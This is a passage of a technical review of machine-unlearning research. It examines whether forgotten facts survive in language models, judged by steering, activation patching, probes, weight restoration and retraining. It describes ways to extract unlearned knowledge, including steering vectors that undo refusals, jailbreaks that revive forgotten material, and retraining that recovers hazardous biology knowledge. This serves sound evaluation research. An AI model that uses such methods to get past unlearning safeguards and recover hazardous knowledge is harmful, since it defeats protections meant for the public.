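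This is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks. Even unrelated questions have fairly similar hidden states, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similar states do not prove the model is retrieving the same facts. The comparison also lacked a retain model. Such a model, trained on 198 of the 200 authors, would share almost everything with the full model, so its early and middle layers might look just as similar.

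Xiang and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original models, which had not been trained on TOFU. The states remained clearly different, which they take as a sign that unlearning had not fully removed the knowledge. But a perfectly unlearned model should also differ from the original, because it should still know the other 198 authors.

Their analysis of the change itself is more useful. For a forget-set question x, they split the difference between the two models at a given layer into two parts:

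h_unlearned(x) = h_full(x) + g + ε(x)

The vector g is the average change over all the questions, and ε(x) is the part of the change specific to question x. For most languages, the size of g stayed about the same from layer to layer, while ε grew towards the output. Unlearning had therefore moved the hidden states for all these questions in a common direction, much like the shift that Palit and colleagues subtracted from their network's output scores. Xiang and colleagues tried the equivalent subtraction inside an unlearned model.

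### A vector computed from other authors

Xiang and colleagues estimated g without using the two authors in the test, because a vector computed from the forget-set questions might have contained some of the answers. They took the full model and made it forget a different group of authors, chosen at random from the retain set. They put questions about those authors to this auxiliary model and to the full model, and averaged the differences between the hidden states at each layer. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the hidden states of the original unlearned model while asking it about the two test authors.

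Qwen regained about 50 percent of its lost performance, and Gemma about 90 percent. Intervening in the middle and later layers worked best in both models. The vectors came from English questions only, yet they also brought back answers in the other four languages. Vectors computed from Chinese questions also worked, and Qwen's best recovery scores with them ranged from 38 percent for Russian to 68 percent for English.

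The vector is unlikely to have contained the missing answers. The questions used to compute it never mentioned the two authors, and both models used to compute it still retained knowledge about them, so any background trace of that knowledge should largely cancel in the subtraction. At each layer, the same vector was also used for every forget-set question. It could make "Kuwait" more likely, but it would then do so even when the question was about a genre or a parent's job. The information that distinguishes one answer from another has to come from h_full(x) + ε(x), which differs between questions and which the model computes from the question and its own weights.

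The vector can clearly make the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. A model that stops replying "I'm not sure" will start guessing, and some facts about TOFU's authors are easy to guess. For example, the name of one forgotten author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, suggests his birthplace, Kuwait City. Xiang and colleagues did not run a control in which they applied the same vector to a retain model trained to refuse questions about these authors.

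In their other results, Qwen models that had learned the same facts only in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish scored between 8 and 16 on the English questions. This gives a rough idea of how well a model could score by guessing, since one that had never learned the facts would presumably do no better. The English-trained model lost 90 points through unlearning, so recovering half of them means gaining about 45 points, well above what guessing seems able to achieve.

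The effect also appears with unlearning methods that don't teach the model to say it doesn't know. Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma after two such methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. Depending on the language, the best recovery scores ranged from 42 to 81 percent for gradient ascent and from 51 to 69 percent for negative preference optimization.

#### How far to trust the 50 and 90 percent

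A large enough push in any direction might disturb whatever blocks the answers, so Xiang and colleagues replaced the steering vector with random vectors of the same size. These produced much smaller and less consistent gains, which shows that the direction matters. The comparison slightly favours the real vector, though, because the Qwen experiment used the random vectors at the strength that suited the real one.

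The main figures should be read as upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues chose that strength and the number of steered layers by checking which settings recovered the most of the forget set, and they reported the best place to intervene. They did this to estimate the most that an attacker could extract, but someone who didn't already have the answers could not tune the vector in this way. The best result will also be partly due to luck, because they tried many settings and a forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, so each answer changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

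A more basic obstacle to using the method as an attack is that computing the vector requires the full model, and anyone who has the full model can ask it the questions directly. An outsider might be able to estimate a similar vector from other models, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what remains in the weights than of how easily an outsider could extract it.

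### Why one vector failed on TOFU and the other worked

Seyitoğlu and colleagues attributed their own failure to the narrowness of the topic. A model learns about Harry Potter from books, articles and scripts, and many paths connect Harry to his best friend. But it may learn an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. If unlearning cuts that one link, steering the model towards the author will not restore it.

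The link cannot always have been cut, because Xiang and colleagues brought back facts of exactly this kind. A better explanation is that the two vectors do different things. Let t be a vector that points towards an author. Adding it to the hidden state of the unlearned model gives

h_full(x) + g + ε(x) + c t

The shift g is still there. The question already names or describes the author, so the model probably needs little help identifying them. Emphasizing the author more could even make things worse, since unlearning trained the model to withhold answers to questions about that author. This would fit the drop in correct answers on some TOFU questions. Subtracting g instead removes what blocks the answers.

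The difference comes from what the researchers subtracted, not from where they read the hidden states. Seyitoğlu and colleagues compared different questions in one model, which isolates the topic, while Xiang and colleagues compared the same questions in two models, which isolates the effect of unlearning. Both groups used states in which a model is about to produce the behaviour in question, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that such states give the strongest steering vectors.

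No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two TOFU experiments differ in other ways. Phi-1.5 is much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma2-9B. Seyitoğlu and colleagues steered only the first token of each answer, while Xiang and colleagues steered every token. The experiments also used different unlearning code and scoring. Applying both vectors to the same unlearned model, with the same facts and scoring, would help test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the topic vector should fail and the reversal vector should succeed.

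The Harry Potter model fits this account less well. It had learned replacement facts, so "Ron" may have been competing with substitutes rather than being blocked by a general mechanism. Strengthening everything connected with Harry Potter could then be enough to make "Ron" more likely than the substitutes. The replacement facts would also explain why Zhong and Raghunathan still got inventions such as the planet Hexaria after removing some of the directions learned in unlearning, since this need not remove every false fact.

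### Can a steering vector carry a fact at all?

The argument that Xiang and colleagues' vector did not supply the answers would be stronger if steering vectors were generally bad at storing facts. Jumle (2026) tested this in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* by trying to store facts in steering vectors for Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, with the models' weights frozen.

Jumle gave a model a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by a few ordinary remarks, and recorded how the sentence changed the late-layer hidden states during those remarks. Jumle used the average change as the steering vector. In a later conversation without the sentence, a program added the vector whenever the subject seemed to match. Jumle then gave the model tasks that needed the fact, such as writing a birthday message to a sister whose name it had stored.

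The models used the fact correctly and coherently in 96 to 98 percent of replies when it was in the prompt, but in no more than 15 percent when they were given the vector instead, at any strength. Stronger vectors made the models say the word more often without using it properly. A typical reply to the question about the dog's name began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog was called Pepper or Max, the vector never improved accuracy above chance, while stating the fact in the prompt raised it to 94 percent.

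Jumle also passed the stored vector at each layer through the model's output matrix to see which words it made most likely. Halfway through the network, the right word typically ranked around 70,000th in a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. It reached the top 10 only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. The vector had therefore stored a word to output, and only in the late layers, where the model selects its next word.

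Jumle attributes this result to the steering vector being a fixed average. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention retrieves the dog's name only when it is relevant to the question. The vector is the same for every question, so it keeps only the part of the sentence's effect that all questions share. The effect of a broad preference, such as being a vegetarian, varies less between questions, and steering with such preferences did influence later replies somewhat, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

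This supports the case for Xiang and colleagues' vector, which was also a fixed average and was used for dozens of questions with different answers. If the vector had contained those answers, the same few names would probably have appeared in reply after reply, as "Pepper" did. Instead, the steered models gave answers that matched the particular questions. The support is limited, because Jumle tested only 12 facts and two models from one family, and the facts came from a prompt instead of from training.

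The result does less to rule out that Seyitoğlu and colleagues' vector supplied the answer. They computed a separate vector for each question and applied it near the output for a single token, which is about the best way to deliver one word, so their vector may well have contained "Ron". But the unlearned model produced that vector itself, from a question that did not mention Ron, so the name must still have come from the model's weights.

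Jumle's experiments on dislikes confirm that the result depends heavily on what is subtracted. To store "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle subtracted the average state for similar sentences about other music, such as rock and classical. This cancelled the shared dislike and left the idea of jazz, so the model recommended jazz. When Jumle instead subtracted the state for "I'm a huge jazz fan", the dislike remained and the model steered away from jazz. The anonymized questions about Harry Potter work like the sentences about other music. Subtracting their state cancels what the questions have in common and leaves the topic.

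A whole hidden state copied from another model for one particular question can carry much more information than these averaged vectors, so such transplants need stricter controls.

### How close this comes to plasticity

Steering meets one condition of the comparison with Hopfield networks because the change is temporary. The weights don't change, and the unlearned model goes back to refusing as soon as the steering stops. Xiang and colleagues' results also make it likely that much of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights.

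The temporary connections in the plastic Hopfield network grow out of the network's own activity, but Xiang and colleagues had to train an auxiliary model, compare it with the full one, and feed the result into a third. Apart from its size, the push was also the same for every question, whereas plasticity strengthens whatever state the network is in.

Their experiment is more like Hinton and Plaut's fast weights. In the camera analogy, the authors in the retain set correspond to the computer screen that one photographs again to work out the correction. The correction worked because unlearning had shifted the hidden states for different authors in much the same way.

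Seyitoğlu and colleagues' vector is closer to plasticity in that it amplifies the model's own response to the question. Both can only help if that response already leans towards the right answer, which may be why the vector worked on a model that was leaking and failed on the others. But plasticity reinforces the whole state, including its errors, whereas the experimenters use anonymized questions to single out the part worth reinforcing, which requires them to judge which words matter.

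Neither experiment shows that a language model can stay in a recovered state by itself. Xiang and colleagues kept steering for as long as the model was answering. Seyitoğlu and colleagues stopped after the first token, but that token remained in the text. If the rest of "Ron Weasley" followed, the model could have completed the name from its first letters, even if its hidden states did not stay near where the vector had pushed them.

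## Moving hidden states and weights between models to find what remains

A steering vector shifts a hidden state, whereas activation patching replaces it with one from another run or another model. The copied state consists of thousands of numbers computed for one particular question, so it could easily contain the answer. The conclusions we can draw from patching therefore depend on which model the state comes from and what the receiving model already knows.

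### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues measure how much of a forgotten fact survives in an unlearned model's hidden states by transplanting them into the full model, which knows the fact. They first give the full model hidden states from the retain model, which never learned the fact, and see how much worse it gets at producing the answer. Then they do the same with states from the unlearned model. If both sets of states make it equally worse, the unlearned model's states carry no more of the fact than the retain model's.

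Each true answer in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, has an opening and a part that carries the fact, such as "historical fiction" after "predominantly writes in the genre of". The full model receives the question and the true answer, and Lee and colleagues record the log-probability s_t that it gives to each token of the fact, given all the text before that token. They then run it again and, at one layer l, overwrite the hidden states from which it predicts those tokens. The damage is the average drop in log-probability over the T tokens of the fact:

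D(l) = (1/T) Σ_t (s_t − s_t^patched)

Call this D_ret(l) when the states come from the retain model and D_unl(l) when they come from the unlearned model. The Unlearning Depth Score for the question is

UDS = Σ_l D_ret(l) · clip(D_unl(l)/D_ret(l), 0, 1) / Σ_l D_ret(l)

where "clip" turns negative ratios into 0 and ratios above 1 into 1. The sums include only layers at which D_ret is above 0.05, since at the others the retain model's states are about as good as the full model's own. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain model.

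Suppose the retain model's states do damage of 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at another, while the unlearned model's states do damage of 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the score is

(2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.8) / (2.0 + 1.0) = (0.5 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.43

A plain average of the two ratios would be 0.53. The weighted score is lower because it gives more weight to the layer that carries more of the fact, where unlearning had less effect. A model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

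Lee and colleagues give a real example in which the answer is "historical fiction". The unlearning method had trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. At layer 13 of a 16-layer model (numbered from 0), the retain model's states did damage of 1.299 and the unlearned model's only 0.299. The overall score was 0.209, so most of the fact remained. The logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to the hidden states of an earlier layer, gave a score of 0.801 for the same question and showed the fact as completely erased at layer 13. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states, so the output matrix could no longer decode them, but the full model's remaining layers still could.

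The last layer of this example suggests that the unlearned model would often have completed the answer by itself once it had the opening words, because they act as a cue that takes it past the point where it would normally start to refuse. Only the final rescaling and the output matrix come after this layer, so a transplant there gives roughly the unlearned model's own prediction. The damage was 0.436, so the unlearned model gave each token of "historical fiction" about 65 percent of the probability that the full model gave it (e^−0.436 ≈ 0.65). For the retain model, the figure was 18 percent.

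### How far to trust the score

To check the scale, Lee and colleagues tested models trained without some of the 20 authors in the forget set. A model trained without 2 of them should score about 0.10, and one trained without 10 should score about 0.50. The actual scores were fairly close, at 0.153 and 0.496 for models with 1 billion parameters, 0.151 and 0.482 with 3 billion, and 0.101 and 0.455 with 8 billion. The full and retain models scored almost exactly 0 and 1, but this doesn't test the scale because they define its ends. The intermediate models knew some authors and not others, so they don't test how well the scale measures facts that a model has half forgotten.

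A larger evaluation compared the Unlearning Depth Score with 19 other measures on the 1-billion-parameter model. One part tested whether each measure could tell 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. The score reached an AUC of 0.971, so it ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly 97.1 percent of the time. TOFU's truth ratio came next with 0.947, followed by the logit lens with 0.927. Lee and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.77 separated the two groups best. None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the result does not show how well the score handles states that an unlearning method has distorted.

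The other part used 150 models unlearned with eight methods at various settings. It tested how stable each measure was when Lee and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision or trained the model briefly on the forget set. The score for lower precision is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

where m and m′ are the measure before and after the change. For the brief training, a similar formula compares the change in the unlearned model with the change in the retain model. The Unlearning Depth Score got 0.968 and 0.900, with a harmonic mean of 0.932, the best of the 20 measures. That is useful for someone who wants to test a model once and not again after every change, but a measure that gave every model the same value would also be perfectly stable. The comparison is also a little uneven, because Lee and colleagues tested each measure only on the models that it had itself classified as unlearned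 and that had kept most of their general usefulness.

The table shows how deeply the eight methods erased the forget set. Lee and colleagues chose one setting per method, using criteria that did not include this score.

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | imitates the original model's predictions with the true answer marked down | 0.871 |
| AltPO | favours a plausible alternative over the true answer | 0.816 |
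| SimNPO | simplified negative preference optimization | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | favours "I don't know" over the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | pushes hidden states towards random targets | 0.667 |
| NPO | negative preference optimization | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed the cut-off of 0.77, and UNDIAL's result is doubtful. Lee and colleagues also ran tests to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. On a scale where 1 means the same result as the retain model, UNDIAL scored only 0.091, so a high depth score doesn't mean that a model resembles the retain model in other ways. The depth score also stops at 1, so it can be the same for a state that lacks the fact and a state too distorted for the full model to use. This matters most for RMU,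 which is designed to distort hidden states.

Plain refusal training came last, but its score depended strongly on the type of question. In one such model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while all other types, including names and titles, scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a name. I think it more likely that the difference comes from where the model has to predict the answer. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, so the model has to predict it exactly where it learned to begin a refusal, whereas a name follows words the test has already supplied, such as "The author's full name is". If this is right, the 0.624 may reflect a hidden state that already points towards a refusal, even though the weights still hold the answer.

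The score needs a retain model, which developers of large models rarely have. Lee and colleagues therefore also scored models by the average damage from the unlearned model's states alone. This ranked the 150 models almost the same way as the original score (rank correlation 0.994). Developers without a retain model can therefore tell which of two methods erased more, but they can't tell whether either erased enough.

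### A receiving model that might complete the fact itself

The full model already contains every fact in the test, so if it gives the right answer after a transplant, its remaining layers may have supplied the fact. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that successful activation patching does not show that the patched state carried a fact if the receiving model already contained it.

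The retain baseline answers much of the objection. The full model has the same chance to fill in the fact when it receives the retain model's states, so D_ret measures only the damage it could not repair. In the "historical fiction" example, the retain model's states did almost no damage at layers 0 to 4, presumably because later layers could still work out the answer. The score excludes layers 0 to 4.

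But the baseline does not account for help that depends on the transplanted state. Suppose an unlearned model still identifies the author Carmen Montenegro but has lost the link from her to historical fiction. Its hidden state might carry her identity into the full model, whose upper layers could then add the genre. The retain model never learned about her, so its state would identify her less well, and the score would count the full model's knowledge as knowledge that survived unlearning. This effect is probably modest, because the full model also gets her name from the question. It disappears at the last layer, where no later layers remain to add information. In the example, the last layer's ratio was 0.254, close to the overall score of 0.209, so the full model's knowledge can't explain much of the overall score.

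#### Transplanting into a model that never saw the fact

Kim and colleagues reversed the direction by copying hidden states from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all of TOFU into a retain model trained without 10 of TOFU's authors. For each token of an answer, they replaced only one vector in the retain model, at one layer and at the position from which the model predicts that token.

Without the transplanted vector, the retain model correctly predicted 61 percent of the tokens in the forgotten answers. This is high because the model received the earlier words of each answer, and many tokens are ordinary words that are easy to predict. With the vector, it predicted every token correctly. The retain model had never learned these facts, so the vector must have supplied the missing information.

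Transplants also worked from intermediate layers, which is more informative than success at the last layer, where the vector already amounts to the full model's prediction. Kim and colleagues define a boundary for each token as the earliest layer at which the transplant succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. The model is still forming the answer before this boundary, and the layers after it only turn the answer into output scores, which the retain model can also do. The boundary varied widely between tokens.

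The transplanted states came from the full model, so this experiment shows where a model forms an answer, not what survives unlearning. To test what survives, one would transplant the unlearned model's states into the retain model. If the retain model then produced the fact, that would be stronger evidence than a low depth score, because neither the question nor the retain model contains the fact. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the unlearned model might hold the fact in a form that only its own layers, or the full model's, can use.

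Kim and colleagues used the boundary to design an unlearning method, also called TULIP. It estimates the boundary for each token with the logit lens and trains the hidden state there to be at right angles to the answer token's row in the output matrix, so that the state no longer raises that token's score. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi on a given date, the full model answered Hina Ameen. After TULIP, the model answered Anaya Jehangir, the same wrong name the retain model gave. With 10 authors to forget, TULIP's average p-value on TOFU's comparison with the retain model was 0.89, while the next best method's was 0.54.

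A model that makes the same mistakes as the retain model gives better evidence of forgetting than one that refuses to answer. But the training removes only the direction that the output matrix uses, and the answer could remain in other directions. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights with 4 bits each, the p-value fell to 0.30. This still passes TOFU's usual threshold of 0.05, but it suggests that small changes in the weights produce much of the effect.

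### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Transplanted hidden states show what a model has computed from its weights, but not which weights unlearning changed. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) looked for the change by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one.

Their experiment relies on a common view of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position separately. Its output is

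M = Σ_i m_i **v**_i

The value vectors **v**_i are weights and stay the same for every question. The coefficients m_i are activations, which the layer computes from the incoming hidden state using another set of weights. On this view, a value vector holds a piece of knowledge, such as a tendency towards words about Harry Potter, and its coefficient determines how strongly the model uses that knowledge for the current question.

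Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients or the output of attention. Hong and colleagues restored each of these in turn, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

recovery = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration)

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's output scores over the next 30 tokens. They tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B on ten well-known concepts each, after unlearning with direct preference optimization or gradient difference, which is the method listed as GradDiff above.

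Restoring the value vectors gave recovery below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention's output in the later layers raised recovery above 0.3 in one setting and above 0.4 in another. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring both attention's output and the coefficients raised it above 0.9.

Part of the gain from restoring attention was indirect, because it also changes the coefficients in later layers. In a stricter version of the test, Hong and colleagues kept everything else at its values from the unlearned model. Restoring attention then contributed only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the last layers' coefficients still gave 0.8 or more.

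The result for the value vectors is convincing, because restoring the originals should have helped if unlearning had worked by damaging them. The result for the coefficients is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks, because the restored coefficients come from the original model's run on the same question. LLaMA has 11,008 coefficients per token in each layer, which is enough to encode an answer, and by the last layers the model is about to produce it. Kim and colleagues showed that even a model that never learned a fact can turn another model's late hidden state into the right output. Restored coefficients might likewise produce the right answer in a model that had never known it.

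With TOFU, one could check this directly by copying the coefficients from the full model into the retain model. The two models' value vectors should still correspond because both models started from the same pretrained one. If recovery were also 0.8 in the retain model, the value vectors would be supplying general vocabulary rather than the forgotten fact.

It's also unclear whether intact value vectors mean intact knowledge. A model with a vector that favours the word "Ron" doesn't necessarily know who Harry Potter's best friend is, because the question also has to activate that vector. This depends on weights in attention and in the first part of the MLP, which Hong and colleagues did not restore separately. If unlearning destroyed the connection between the question and the vector, the model would have lost the fact while keeping every value vector.

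### Tracing a concept in the weights

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, a later benchmark, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) multiplied individual value vectors by the output matrix to see which tokens each one makes more likely. Most vectors show no clear pattern, but the top tokens for one included "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry". The researchers call a vector with a clear pattern like this a concept vector.

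LLaMA-2-7B and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 value vectors. The researchers used a simple score to discard 30 percent of the vectors in each layer, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each of the rest expressed a concept, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that vector's concept but left answers about five other concepts much the same. This left 285 vectors in the benchmark, 105 from LLaMA and 180 from OLMo.

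The noise test shows that the original models used these vectors to answer questions, which the list of tokens alone could not show. After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or direct preference optimization, LLaMA's concept vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and their lists of top tokens were nearly unchanged. The restoration experiment agrees with this and adds evidence, which cosine similarity cannot provide, that the small remaining differences had almost no effect on the output.

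A model that had never read about Harry Potter would presumably have no vector for the topic, so an unchanged vector is evidence against full erasure. But the benchmark includes only concepts with a clearly localized vector, and Hong and colleagues stress that a vector may hold only part of the knowledge about a concept, or may also hold other knowledge. They treat changing the vector as necessary but not sufficient for erasure.

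The unlearning in this test was also not very selective. The benchmark measures the word overlap between a model's answers before and after unlearning. After gradient ascent, LLaMA's overlap was 0.347 on the target concepts and 0.377 on unrelated ones, so its answers changed almost as much on topics it should have kept. Direct preference optimization left a somewhat larger gap, with 0.377 on the target concepts and 0.461 on unrelated ones. Unchanged concept vectors are less surprising in a model that has mostly become worse at answering in general.

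The most relevant result for the comparison with Hopfield networks comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They increased the coefficients of the concept vectors in unlearned models and brought back some of the forgotten material. Damaging the vectors directly made the jailbreaks less successful. Unlike the restored coefficients in the 2024 experiment, the unlearned model produced these higher coefficients itself in response to a prompt. This is therefore a better example of a temporary state reaching stored knowledge, provided the prompt does not contain the answer.

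### Reading the hidden states with a trained probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues did not transplant anything, but trained probes to read answers from an unlearned model's hidden states. Their theorem about secrets that the output conceals splits the hidden state R into a part along a direction v, which the output matrix barely reads, and everything else. The information about a secret S in the hidden state then satisfies

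I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

Here μ_S is the average position along v for a given secret, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. N is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. If N is three times τ², the hidden state holds at least ½ log 4 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, or one bit, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

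The assumptions fit language models poorly. The noise must be normally distributed and independent of both the text and the secret. But a language model computes its hidden state from the text without randomness, so there is no such noise once the text is fixed. Also, if the secret can take only finitely many values, such as years or names, the entropy power is zero, so the lower bound is zero too.

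The limit on what the output reveals has a different weakness, because it measures only information beyond what is already in the question. Once the question is fixed, the model's output depends only on its random choice of tokens. The measure is therefore zero for every such model, including one that answers every question correctly. The geometric idea behind the theorem is still sound, but the evidence that knowledge survives has to come from the experiments.

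For these, Reisizadeh and colleagues used TOFU, WMDP (which tests hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons), and a set of news articles. Several unlearned models reproduced almost none of the original text of the news articles, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it.

On hazardous biology, how well RMU compared with other methods depended on the test. It looked best on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was 31.2 percent, compared with about 42 percent for negative preference optimization and its simplified form, and 25 percent for guessing. But when a probe generated written answers from the hidden states, RMU leaked considerably more than those two methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a disturbance at a single position can make a model fail a multiple-choice question while its hidden states still contain the information for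 a full answer.

Some of that material may have come from the probe's own training. For the small Llama model used with TOFU, an output matrix has more than 250 million adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the forget set, or about 320 questions and answers. If they chose these at random, the probe saw other facts about the authors it was tested on. It could learn, for example, that one author is from Seoul and use that to guess a parent's name.

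The models had also forgotten less than is usually described. Before unlearning, only 26.7 percent of their answers to TOFU's forget-set questions logically implied the true answer. Negative preference optimization reduced this to 18.6 percent, so a good deal of the knowledge was still visible in the output without any probe.

#### Training against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used their probes to build an unlearning method, PARS. During unlearning, PARS trains probes at several layers to recover the forget set from the model's hidden states, then trains the model to make that recovery harder. For the news question about the year of Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, the probe at layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of 2005 after PARS.

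On TOFU, PARS lowered the share of answers that implied the truth to 13.0 percent. But with 64 sampled answers per question, leakage was 73.7 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for negative preference optimization and 84.3 percent before unlearning. Some of this leakage must come from guessing, since 64 attempts at a yes-or-no question will almost always include the right answer. Testing a retain model the same way would show how much of it does.

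PARS also appears to suppress answers too strongly on another measure, which compares the probability of the least likely tokens in the forget-set answers with what the model would typically give. Lower values count as better forgetting. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. A model that had never been trained on the authors would hardly score that low. Avoiding an answer this strongly can itself be a sign that the model was trained on it, as with the methods that removed more than 100 percent of the access in Skow and colleagues' multilingual tests.

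### Decodable, used or stored

A probe can show that an answer is decodable from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In the stag-party example, the probe decoded the right year, but the model then gave a wrong one. To find out whether a model uses some information, one has to change that information and see whether the output changes, as Hong and colleagues did by adding noise to concept vectors.

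The Unlearning Depth Score also involves an intervention, but in the full model. It tests whether the full model can use the unlearned model's hidden states, even if the unlearned model doesn't use them itself. This is an advantage when testing for erasure, because the test should detect knowledge that a model has stopped using. However, the unlearned model itself recalls nothing during the test, whereas the overloaded Hopfield network returns to the memory through its own activity.

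A fact can be stored in the weights even when the hidden states do not carry it. When an overloaded Hopfield network starts from random activity, for example, its connections contain every pattern, but its activity resembles none of them, so nobody could decode a stored pattern from it. A probe or transplant that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence of erasure. A positive result is more informative. If the unlearned model's hidden state carries an answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the probe's training, and the retain model's states do not carry it, the unlearned model's weights must have supplied it.

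The layer where a transplant works may not be the layer whose weights store the fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction by swapping activations or weights between two models that receive the same input. Swapping activations shows where information starts to affect the output, such as a point where attention passes it on, while swapping weights gives evidence about where the information comes from. For example, an earlier layer may retrieve an author's birthplace, which only affects the output several layers later. Similarly, the restoration experiment found where unlearning had changed the model's behaviour, which may not be where the model originally stored the knowledge.

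In an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly where a fact is stored, so researchers cannot check whether a method for locating it is right. *LACUNA* (2026) inserts personal details of invented people into chosen weights, so it can check whether an unlearning method changes those weights or only the output. This comes closest to a Hopfield network, where the formula for the connections specifies exactly how each pattern is stored. However, facts confined to chosen weights may be easier to locate, and perhaps to remove, than facts that a model has spread through its weights during ordinary training.

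## Retraining on a few facts, and what fast relearning proves

Retraining an unlearned model changes its weights permanently, so it doesn't produce a temporary state like those of the plastic Hopfield network. But retraining can still show what the weights contained beforehand. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 785 facts, and a tester then retrains it on 628 of them. If the model now also answers questions about the other 157 correctly, and nobody could have worked out those answers from the 628, the answers must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

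Retraining can also recover facts that steering and probing miss, because it can rebuild a path that unlearning has cut between a question and a stored fact. But models also learn new facts through training, so recovery through retraining needs more careful controls.

### Four explanations of a recovered answer

When a retrained model gives an answer it had stopped giving, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

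| Explanation | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving facts | The weights still held the answer, and retraining made it accessible. | Retrain a model that never learned the facts. If it does just as well, nothing needs to have survived. |
| Repaired answering | Unlearning had damaged the ability to answer questions, and retraining restored it. | Test answers that nobody could guess, and check whether scores on unrelated questions rise too. |
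| Inference | The retraining facts made the tested facts easy to guess. | Test facts that are independent of the retraining facts. |
| New learning | The retraining text contained the answers. | Keep the tested answers out of the text. |

The model that never learned the facts is the most useful control, because it can infer and learn from the retraining text much as the unlearned model can. But unlearning has not damaged its ability to answer, so retraining has nothing to repair. A stricter control would put this model through the same unlearning procedure and then retrain both models. If the model that had once learned the facts still did better, a repaired ability to answer could not explain the difference.

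### Facts that do not give one another away

In 2024, this kind of test was worked out most fully by Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, a model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. After successful unlearning, the weights should give no hint of which world the model came from:

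I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is the mutual information, or how much information the weights contain about the answer. Training on facts unrelated to Y cannot add information about Y. If the retrained model does better than guessing, the weights already contained that information before retraining.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on false answers. They unlearned the facts as plain statements, then retrained and tested the model with four-option questions. Three of their sets contained facts that the model knew from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate subjects, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity with near-duplicates removed. In each set, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157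 others. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The rate was at least 88 percent in all three sets when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Accuracy on the event years recovered even after RMU strong enough to lower the model's score on retained questions to 25 percent.

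The recovery rate slightly overstates weak recoveries because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means the unlearned model scores about 53. Guessing alone gives 25, so the model has still regained (53 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 80 percent, of what it knew beyond guessing.

One would also expect such a large effect from so few facts if the damage were shared, but not if it were random, as in Stone and Jupp's networks. Unlearning probably damaged all the facts in much the same way, so retraining on some of them undid the damage to the others.

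Pretrained facts are rarely fully independent, though. One test question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975). A model that retains the date of Franco's death can infer the answer, because Juan Carlos became king within days of it. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be reconstructed from knowledge the model was not trained to forget. There is also no matching model trained without text about the twentieth century to serve as a control.

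#### Invented birthdays

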